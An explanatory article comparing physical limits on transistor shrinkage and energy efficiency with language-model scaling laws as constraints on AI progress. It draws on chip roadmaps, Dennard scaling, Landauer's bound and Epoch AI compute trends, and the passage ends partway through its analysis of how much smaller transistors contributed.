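# Chip limits and language-model scaling limits: which is the greater threat to AI progress?

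## What are Moore's law and the scaling laws of language models?

Moore's law is the observed trend that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that describe how a language model's ability to predict text depends on its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. AI developers have relied on both. Each generation of chips made arithmetic cheaper, and developers spent the savings, along with a great deal of new money, on larger models that worked better. Both trends may reach limits, because physics restricts how small a working transistor can be, and making a language model larger may at some point stop improving it.

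### Transistors and Moore's law

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. In the type that processors use, current flows between two contacts, the source and the drain, along a short channel of silicon. A third contact, the gate, lies over the channel behind a very thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that turns the current on or off. Engineers wire a few transistors together into a circuit called a logic gate, which takes in 1s and 0s and puts out a 1 or a 0. An AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Enough logic gates together can add and multiply, which is most of what a chip does when it trains a language model.

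Moore's law began as an observation about cost. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that packing more components onto one piece of silicon makes each of them cheaper, until the circuit grows so complex that too many copies come out faulty. So at any given time, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965, found that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

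A decade later the forecast had held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined what had driven the growth and whether it could continue. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, much of which meant wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer, but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

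People now use "Moore's law" to mean that slower rate. Intel's *Press Kit* adds that the doubling comes with minimal rise in cost. The popular press also used the name for the doubling of processor speed, which, according to the National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications*, went well beyond Moore's narrow observation about the economics of chip making. Much of the increase in speed came from a different trend.

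### Dennard scaling

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when a chip maker shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, by the same factor κ (typically 1.4 per generation). According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), the heat from each square millimetre of chip is proportional to the number of logic gates in it, times the capacitance of each gate (roughly, the charge it takes to raise the voltage), times the clock rate (cycles per second), times the square of the voltage.

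| Quantity | Change per generation | With κ = 1.4 | If the voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | κ² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Capacitance per gate | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock rate | κ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | 1/κ² | 0.51 | 1 |
| Power per unit area (the product) | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |

So a new generation of chips could hold twice as many gates, run them 1.4 times as fast and give off no more heat per square millimetre. The last column shows that if the voltage stays fixed, the same shrinkage doubles that heat.

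Supply voltage more or less stopped falling in the early 2000s. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains why. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even below it. How sharply this leakage falls off depends on the thermal voltage, which reflects the random motion of electrons at a given temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor. Each cut in the threshold therefore raised the leakage exponentially. Once designers could no longer lower the threshold, they could lower the supply voltage only by giving up speed.

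Heat was already building up by then, because designers had been raising clock rates faster than Dennard's rule allowed. The fastest processors drew 5 to 10 watts in 1990 and 100 to 150 watts in 2004, according to the National Academies. Power then stopped rising because cooling could not keep up. Accounts date the end of Dennard scaling anywhere from 2004 to 2007. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) dates the halt in clock rates to 2007.

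Transistors still kept shrinking. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, later became the usual hardware for AI. Each manufacturing generation, or process node, still has a name such as "2 nm", but Shape of Code notes that since about 2014 these names have had no connection to the size of anything on the chip.

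### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, software runs an enormous amount of text through the model. At each point in the text, it adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The model produced by pretraining is called a base model.

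The measure of success is the loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, on average, in text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that really came next. Suppose that two models predict the sentence "The cat drank the milk", with one token per word, the first word given, and invented probabilities.

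| Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: surprise | Model B: probability | Model B: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| drank | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| milk | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Loss (average) | | 2.13 | | 1.75 |

Model B has the lower loss, so it predicts better. No model could reach zero loss on ordinary text, because it would have to be certain of every word, and a sentence that begins with "The" can continue in thousands of ways. The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data.

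Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token: two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a main pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The model has roughly a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token, so the run took about 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴.

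Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as solving math problems or fixing software, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Raschka says that the model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that the later phases let it access that knowledge. Loss measures only how well the model predicts text, so a low loss doesn't guarantee success at tasks, though Raschka is struck by how closely it still tracks the performance that users notice.

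### What a scaling law describes

To measure how loss depends on scale, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided that data and compute were plentiful. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, if the developer divided the compute well between a larger model and more data. Under this scaling law, multiplying compute by the same factor cuts the loss by the same percentage each time, so a hundredfold increase cuts it by about 21% and a thousandfold increase by about 29%. Model B's loss in the table is 18% below Model A's, and on this trend a gap of that size would require nearly fifty times the compute.

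The pattern held over about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end but wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a version in which only the part of the loss above an irreducible floor falls by a constant percentage. It also treats any such law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions give different slopes.

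*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law fits, describes disagreement even on how many tokens a developer should use per parameter. Researchers choose different equations, training set-ups and fitting methods, and each choice can change the answer. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) remarks that practitioners understand much of this from experience, with little theory behind it.

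Developers use the laws anyway, because they have to choose a design before paying for the full run. Microsoft AI trained a "ladder" of smaller models, fitted a scaling law to their losses, and used it to estimate how much more compute the old design would need to match each proposed change. The company wanted evidence from several rungs because improvements seen in small models often fade as compute grows.

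### How money sustains both trends, and where they meet

Moore's law lasted as long as it did partly because chip makers worked to keep it true. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, describes the forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy that put engineers under pressure to deliver the breakthroughs it required. Chip sales paid for the research, which has become much more labor-intensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that keeping up the two-year doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

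A scaling law depends on money in a different way, because it relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, with no reference to dates. If developers stopped spending, the relationship would still hold, but nobody would carry out the larger training runs it describes. Scaling laws also encourage spending. Wolfe points out in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that developers are more confident paying for a more expensive run when they can predict its result.

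The two trends are linked by the price of compute. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, training compute is the product of training time, the number of processors, the peak speed of each, and the fraction of that speed actually used. Better chips raise the peak speed. If price-performance (the computing power that a dollar of chips buys) doubles every two years, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait between six and seven years for ten times the compute, which on Kaplan's figures lowers the loss by 11%. A developer who doesn't want to wait that long can buy ten times as many chips, or look for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that give the same result for less compute.

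If chips stopped improving, extra compute would still help language models as much as before, but it would require more hardware. Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer interviewed in Penn Engineering's *In Question*, expects data centres to sprawl in that case, and his colleague André DeHon expects the gap between rich organisations and everyone else to widen. If the scaling laws broke down, language models would gain little from extra compute, even if it kept getting cheaper.

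### Kinds of limit and how to compare them

People use the word "limit" for three different things. A fundamental limit is one that no amount of money, engineering or time can overcome for a given technology. A practical bottleneck is a shortage of power, chips, data or money that slows growth but could in principle be relieved. A limit of one method blocks that way of doing something but leaves other ways open.

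Moore's 1975 paper describes a fundamental limit, a practical limit and a method that was running out. The charge on the electron and the atomic structure of matter set a minimum size for devices, though Moore thought the industry was still far above it. Defects in the silicon restricted the size of a chip, but Moore saw no fundamental barrier to reducing them and expected makers to keep doing so as long as it was profitable. Chip makers had nearly exhausted the gains from clever layout, and growth continued without them at half the pace.

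Computing has kept improving by moving to new technologies. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) lists mechanical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, each cheaper and faster than the one before. Some AI researchers now make a similar argument about language models. They think the models' structure, or the way developers train them, will keep them from learning as people do. A handful have left frontier AI companies to work out what to build instead, according to the news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. If they are right, AI could keep improving after language models reach their limit.

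How much a limit matters depends on more than whether it is fundamental. To compare threats to AI progress, we can ask how certain each limit is, how soon it will take effect, and how easily engineers can get around it. A limit is more certain when we know its mechanism and have measured the quantities involved, and less certain when it rests on a trend or an intuition. How soon it takes effect depends on how far away it is and how fast we are approaching it. A workaround may be cheap or ruinously expensive, and it may recover all of the lost progress or only some.

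The end of Dennard scaling shows that a limit can be almost certain, yet take decades to bind and then be partly avoidable. Dennard's own 1974 paper noted that not every voltage could shrink, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, but the limit took about thirty years to bind. Chip makers then quickly got around part of it by putting more cores on each chip. Programmers had to rewrite software to run on many cores at once, and the National Academies warned that even a small portion of a program that must run step by step limits how much faster the whole program can run. Training a language model divides unusually well among many processors, so AI lost less than most software did.

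## How close are transistors to their physical limits?

Chip makers are close to the limit of how tightly they can pack silicon transistors, but the transistors still use far more energy than physics requires. The Belgian research centre imec, which develops its roadmaps with companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC (which makes Nvidia's chips), expects the spacing between transistors to stop shrinking around 2030. The industry then plans to stack transistors on top of each other, which would keep density rising, though much more slowly than under Moore's law.

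### What a "2 nm" chip measures

Gate pitch and metal pitch describe a chip better than the name of its process node. Gate pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring transistor gates, and metal pitch is the same distance for the chip's finest wires. In imec's 2-nanometre (nm) generation, the gate pitch is about 48 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the metal pitch is 22 nm, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nm, so one gate pitch spans nearly 90 repeats.

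Node names also mislead anyone who compares manufacturers. Intel's 18A (18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm) has gates 50 nm apart, while TSMC's "3 nm" process has them 45 nm apart. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has a process roughly comparable to other companies' 5 or 6 nm, yet its metal pitch of 32.5 nm is finer than the 36 nm of Intel's 18A, according to Centrum.cz's *CEO Intelu*, a Czech news report. Pitch alone doesn't determine density, which also depends on how tightly designers lay out the circuits. SMIC's process holds about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly fewer than an older Intel process called Intel 4. At that density, each transistor has a square of silicon about 94 nm on a side.

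### Why transistors get worse as they shrink

A transistor should block current when it is off, but a short channel makes this harder. The gate blocks current by raising an energy barrier between the source and the drain. When they are close together, the drain's electric field lowers the barrier, and current leaks through even with no voltage on the gate. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* describes how chip makers responded by changing the transistor's shape. Older, flat transistors had a gate on one side of the channel. In the 2010s manufacturers turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides, and the 2 nm generation uses a stack of thin horizontal nanosheets with the gate on all four sides. The channel also has to be thin so that no part of it is far from the gate.

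Transistors also leak through tunnelling. An electron has a small chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and the chance rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. This first became a problem for chip makers in the gate's insulator, which was only about 1.2 nm thick by the early 2000s. In 2007 Intel switched to an insulator based on hafnium, which can be thicker without weakening the gate's control of the channel. In silicon, tunnelling straight from source to drain becomes serious when the channel is about 5 nm long. A thicker insulator can't prevent this, because the thickness of the barrier is the length of the channel. But imec doesn't expect channels shorter than 10 nm until the A2 (2 angstroms) node, which is due in the 2040s.

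Heat limits how sharply any such transistor can switch. At temperature T, the share of electrons with enough energy to clear a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A gate voltage V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so it multiplies the current by at most e^(qV/kT). To get ten times the current at room temperature (300 K), a designer therefore needs at least

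V = (kT/q) × ln 10 = 25.9 mV × 2.303 ≈ 60 mV.

In an ideal transistor, each 60 mV cut in the threshold voltage multiplies the leakage current by ten. For a transistor that is off to leak only a hundred-thousandth of the current that flows at its threshold, the threshold must therefore be at least 300 mV, and the supply voltage must be higher still. This exponential rise in leakage ended Dennard scaling and largely explains why supply voltages remain around 0.7 or 0.8 volts. A gate on all four sides brings a real transistor closer to the ideal 60 mV but can't get below it.

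Thinning the channel to stop leakage also makes the chip slower. A channel shorter than 10 nm must also be less than 10 nm thick, and imec warns that in silicon this thin, the mobility of the charge carriers (how readily they move in an electric field) drops dramatically. This is partly because the carriers scatter off the silicon's rough top and bottom surfaces. The transistor then passes less current when it is on, so it takes longer to charge the next transistor's gate.

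Wires also get worse as they shrink. If a wire's width and height both shrink by a factor of 1.4, its cross-section halves and its resistance per millimetre doubles. Resistance rises even more in thin copper wires, because an electron in copper normally travels about 40 nm between collisions, so in a wire 11 nm wide it keeps hitting the sides. The wire also needs a lining to stop copper from seeping into the insulator, and the lining takes up part of the width. Mujtaba reports in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* that imec plans to replace copper with ruthenium from about 2031, with air gaps between the wires, and may later use platinum cobalt oxide.

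Manufacturers also can't keep making chips bigger, as they did in the early years of Moore's law. A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern from a mask (also called a reticle) onto the silicon, and the largest area it can print in one exposure is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, measures 814 square millimetres. The next machines from the Dutch company ASML print finer lines, but they shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. With masks of the usual size, that halves the area of each exposure. The reticle limit is a practical bottleneck set by equipment and industry standards. Nvidia has already partly got around it by joining two large chips in its B200 processor.

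### What has stalled and what still improves

Shrinking has stalled most visibly in on-chip memory. Processors keep the data they need soonest in SRAM, a fast memory that typically uses six transistors to hold each bit. An SRAM cell in TSMC's N3E process measures 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in N5, the previous full generation, even though TSMC made the logic about 60% denser. TSMC claims roughly 20% denser SRAM at 2 nm. Designers have little room to shrink the cell further because they already pack it more tightly than other circuits. Its transistors must also match each other closely or the cell may lose its bit, and smaller transistors are harder to match because they vary more.

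The stall matters for AI because a chip that can't store enough data nearby has to wait for it to arrive. Always Be Curious describes feeding data to the processor, rather than arithmetic, as the bottleneck in modern AI chips.

Logic chips are still improving, but in much smaller steps than under Dennard scaling. According to 聯合新聞網's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*, a Taiwanese news report, TSMC plans to start production on its A14 process in 2028 and promises up to 15% more speed than its 2 nm process at the same power, or up to 30% less power at the same speed. A13, a shrunken version due in 2029, will take up 6% less area than A14.

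### Where density comes from after pitch stops shrinking

Designers build logic out of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks for functions such as AND. Cells in the same library share one height, and their width depends largely on the gate pitch, so cell height times gate pitch is a common rough measure of logic area. The table shows the figures Tom's Hardware gives for imec's May 2026 roadmap and the relative density calculated from them.

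| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Height × pitch (nm²) | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.25 |

The gate pitch stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5, but density still rises by more than 20% at each step. Over the twelve years from N2 to A3, density grows 3.25-fold, doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years would increase it 64-fold over the same period.

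Most of that gain comes from shorter cells. Engineers count a cell's height in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across it, and imec plans to go from six tracks to three, which gives a factor of 2. Placing the wires closer together shortens the cells by a further factor of about 1.3. Moving the gates closer together contributes a factor of only 1.23.

To reduce the height of the cells, engineers have to rearrange the wiring and the transistors. Power now reaches the transistors from above, sometimes through 15 or more layers of metal. Backside power delivery brings it in from underneath, which leaves more room on top for signals. The larger change is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Chips need both n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current, and p-type transistors, in which the gaps left by missing electrons carry it. Chip makers have always put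 the two types side by side with a space between them. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the space no longer adds to the height of the cell.

Stacking should make memory denser as well. An SRAM cell made of CFETs in imec's preferred layout would take up over 40% less area than one made of A14 nanosheets, according to All About Industries' *Two-row CFET technology for the A7 technology node*. imec also wants to divide a processor into layers and make each in the process that suits it, using the newest and most expensive process only for the densest logic. The base that connects the layers, which today mostly carries signals, would then hold memory too. Always Be Curious reports a plan to raise the base's memory density from about 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre by A2.

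More transistors don't automatically make a faster chip. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes how researchers simulated a loop of 15 CFET inverters (circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa) to measure how fast a signal would travel around it. Smaller cells have narrower channels, which carry less current, so the loop slows down unless engineers compensate. To make the A7 version about as fast as 2 nm nanosheets, the researchers had to cut the stray capacitance around the gate. A5 required an insulating wall between neighbouring transistors and a new gate shape. For A3, they also had to orient the silicon crystal differently in the n-type and p-type transistors, which raised the current by up to 20%. These changes were all meant to keep the speed constant while limiting the rise in heat per unit area.

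Heat is likely to get harder to manage. Tom's Hardware points out that stacked transistors produce more heat in the same area and that this heat is harder to remove.

No one makes CFETs commercially yet. TSMC has shown test circuits of about 1,000 transistors. *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, imec's September 2026 progress report, describes a rise from 45% to 85% in the share of bottom transistors that survived manufacturing. That is a big improvement for a laboratory, but a commercial processor has tens of billions of transistors, and nearly all of them have to work.

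In June, IBM (2026) announced its own stacked design, with nearly twice the density of the 2 nm chip it unveiled in 2021. IBM calls the design "0.7 nm", but no part of it is that small, and its wires are 16 to 18 nm apart. IBM's *What is a nanostack?* explains that the company bonds one wafer of transistors on top of another and staggers the transistors like bricks. IBM projects that the design will be 50% faster than its 2 nm technology and use 70% less energy, which is much more optimistic than imec's simulation. The company says it still has to improve heat transfer, inspection and design software.

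### How firm the dates are

imec's sequence of technologies is steadier than its timetable. Accounts differ on A3, which Tom's Hardware dates to 2038 and Mujtaba to 2040. Mujtaba adds that the years on the second roadmap mark the end of development, not the start of production. That would widen the gap, since production comes after development. imec's own articles from 2026 discuss the nodes in order without attaching years to them. The better-supported date for the May roadmap is 2038, because Always Be Curious, working from the same presentation, puts the following node, A2, at around 2041. Mujtaba's roadmap has A2 in 2043.

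The roadmap dates have been slipping. About a year before the May roadmap, imec had scheduled A3 for 2035, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*, and Bits&Chips described an earlier roadmap that reached A2 by 2036. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that CFETs would reach the market in 2036, with A5. That is three years later than imec had estimated in the middle of that year, according to the Chinese news report *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (凤凰网, 2026). The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a separate industry forecast, has moved its date for a half-pitch of 8 nm (lines 16 nm apart) from 2028 to 2033. It seems safest to treat all the years in these roadmaps as the earliest likely ones.

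### Channels a few atoms thick

Stacking only postpones the problem of short channels. For A2, imec plans to replace the silicon in the channel with a two-dimensional material, a crystal whose layers are each about 0.7 nm thick. The main candidates are compounds of a metal with sulphur or selenium, such as molybdenum disulphide. Charge carriers stay fairly mobile in these materials even when the film is very thin, so the gate could control a very short channel without the loss of current that occurs in thin silicon.

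The thinness that makes these materials attractive also makes them hard to work with. Growing good crystals usually takes about 1,000 °C and special surfaces, so engineers often grow the layer elsewhere and transfer it to the chip. The standard method of depositing an insulator relies on free chemical bonds at the surface, and these materials have almost none. Chip makers tune silicon by firing foreign atoms into it, but replacing even one atom has a much larger effect in so thin a layer, and imec's researchers see no clear alternative to this method yet. Unlike silicon, no single two-dimensional material has proved best for both types of transistor.

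In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC presented the most convincing demonstration so far of transistors based on 2D materials. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026) reports that they made n-type transistors with molybdenum disulphide and p-type transistors with a tungsten compound, both on standard 300 mm wafers. The gate pitch was 50 nm, a first for such materials, and the channels were as short as 28 nm. The p-type transistors, long the weaker kind, performed nearly as well as the best laboratory examples.

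Intel's 18A already has a gate pitch of 50 nm in silicon, and a 28 nm channel is well above the length at which silicon fails. The experiment therefore showed that factories could make these transistors with ordinary equipment, but not whether they will beat silicon at the sizes where chip makers would need them. Of the transistors made, 94% worked, meaning that their highest current was more than 100,000 times their lowest. At that rate, a chip with 100 billion transistors would have six billion faulty ones.

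### The least energy a computation can use

For energy, one limit applies regardless of what a computer is made of. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. To see why, imagine a bit stored as a single gas molecule in a box with a partition, where the left half means 0 and the right half means 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to bring the molecule to the left half without knowing where it started. The machine can remove the partition, which leaves the molecule free to roam the whole volume V, and then push in a piston until only the left half remains. When the available volume is v, the molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so the work is

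W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of this work ends up as heat in the surroundings. At 300 K, this heat is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The same minimum applies to erasing any bit, because erasure turns two possible states into one. That lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

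Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The newer B200's figures are about 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts, or 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is roughly 150 million times Landauer's bound. The comparison overstates the waste, because a single multiplication switches many transistors and erases many bits.

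A practical switch has to use more energy than Landauer's bound to be reliable. Random thermal motion can push a switch over an energy barrier E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). At the bound, where E is kT ln 2, that probability is one half. An error rate of one in 10¹⁵ requires a barrier of about 35 kT, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is fifty times the bound. Ordinary circuits turn this energy into heat each time they switch.

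### How much more efficient silicon chips could become

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how far chip makers could cut energy use with the present kind of circuit. CMOS is the name for circuits that pair n-type with p-type transistors, as nearly all processors do. The model has two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

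energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

The researchers gave each quantity a range of values that it might have at the limit, for a calculation on 4-bit numbers.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
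| Average length of a charged wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Charged wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and about the same for the wires, so even transistors that used no energy would save only about half of the total. That total corresponds to roughly 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got an average of 5 × 10¹⁵. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which lowers the figure to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit operations. This is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100 and about 130 times that of the B200.

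The headline range, a further improvement of 50 to 1,000 times over 2023 chips, covers about one standard deviation on either side of the central estimate, so under the model there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside it.

The upper end looks optimistic because it depends on low voltages. The energy used in the wires falls with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut it by a factor of 36. But at 0.1 volts, the 60 mV rule limits a transistor's current when on to about 50 times its current when off, so a chip with billions of these transistors would leak continuously. The model leaves out this leakage. Ho and colleagues call their estimate a first pass and say later work should examine leakage and whether lower voltages are feasible.

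Even the central estimate leaves room for much larger training runs. With a year's worth of the world's energy consumption, chips at that limit could perform about 10³⁵ operations in one training run, which Ho and colleagues put at ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That figure is based on energy alone, and Ho and colleagues note that developers would also have to pay for such a run and build a large enough cluster.

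### Which limits apply to any computer

Electrons lose mobility in very thin films of silicon and similar crystals, a problem that two-dimensional materials are meant to avoid. Tunnelling affects every electronic switch, but the channel length at which it becomes serious depends on the material. Electrons in molybdenum disulphide respond to forces as if they were heavier than electrons in silicon, so they tunnel less and would permit a shorter channel. Wire resistance affects any circuit that sends signals through metal, though light can carry some signals instead.

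The 60 mV rule covers every transistor in which electrons use thermal energy to cross an energy barrier, so it applies to CFETs and two-dimensional channels too. Cooling helps because the limit is proportional to temperature. At 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen, the limit is about 15 mV, but refrigeration also uses energy. Researchers have built transistors that use tunnelling to switch more sharply, but these have generally carried too little current to replace ordinary ones.

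Landauer's bound is the only limit here that doesn't depend on the device. It applies to any machine that erases information, whether it computes with electrons, light or gears, and the only way around it is reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Today's chips use so much more energy than the bound requires that engineers will reach the limits of silicon and wiring long before they get near it.

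## How much does AI's growth in computing depend on smaller transistors?

Smaller transistors contributed only a small part of the growth in training compute, about 7% if Nvidia's account of its own chips is right and perhaps 17% on a more generous count. Developers got most of the growth by buying more chips and running them for longer. Neither the number of chips nor the length of training runs can keep rising at recent rates for many more years. Once they level off, AI will depend much more on how fast chips improve.

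### Where the growth has come from

The amount of computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated set of figures from the research group Epoch AI. The latest part of the trend is the least certain, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025.

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of three factors behind the growth, using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time. The factors multiply, so each one's share in the last column is calculated from logarithms. Chip speed, for example, contributed ln 1.41 / ln 3.65, or about 27%.

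| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 41% |
| Length of training | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |
| Product | 3.65x | | |

The training compute of the same group of models grew 4.17x a year, somewhat faster than the product of the three numbers, because Epoch AI doesn't know all three for every model. Developers may also have learned to use more of each chip's peak speed. Among the 22 models with data, the fraction they used rose about 1.1x a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth. Counting from 2017 raises the figure for chip speed to 1.6x.

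*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a separate dataset, reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5x a year, and attributes this growth to more and better chips. Multiplying Epoch AI's figures for chip speed and chip numbers gives a similar rate of 2.4x.

### What made the chips faster

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken down the gains in the company's chips. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) found that a single H100 runs a trained model about 1,000 times faster than a single K20X from 2012. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200 and found a gain of about 5,000 times in twelve years.

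| Source of the gain | Over 10 years | Over 12 years | Share of 12-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16x | 32x | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2x | 2x | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | | 2x | 8% |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x | |

Shorter number formats helped most. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, while the B200 can work with 4-bit ones, and arithmetic on shorter numbers takes much less circuitry. On an old 45 nm process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers took 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and 7,700 square micrometres of circuitry, while multiplying two 8-bit integers took 0.2 picojoules and 282 square micrometres. Designers could therefore fit far more multipliers on a chip, and the rounding harms language models surprisingly little.

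Complex instructions saved energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A processor has to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it applies to, and this overhead uses about 30 picojoules on the same older manufacturing process. A single multiplication and addition uses 1.5 picojoules, one-twentieth as much. Nvidia's newer chips have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers. One of these uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, with roughly the same overhead.

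The move from a 28 nm process to a 4 nm one contributed only a factor of 3. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog about Dally's 2023 talk, describes this as a change from a generation ago, when chip engineers essentially relied on smaller transistors to make chips faster.

### How much to credit to smaller transistors

A threefold gain in twelve years is 3^(1/12), or about 1.10x a year. The earlier figure of 2.5x in ten years gives the same rate. As a share of the growth in training compute, that is

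ln 1.10 / ln 3.65 ≈ 7%.

If chip makers had stopped improving their processes and nothing else had changed, the product of the three factors would have fallen from about 3.65x to 3.33x a year. After ten years at the slower rate, developers would have had 40% as much compute as they otherwise would, putting them eight to nine months behind.

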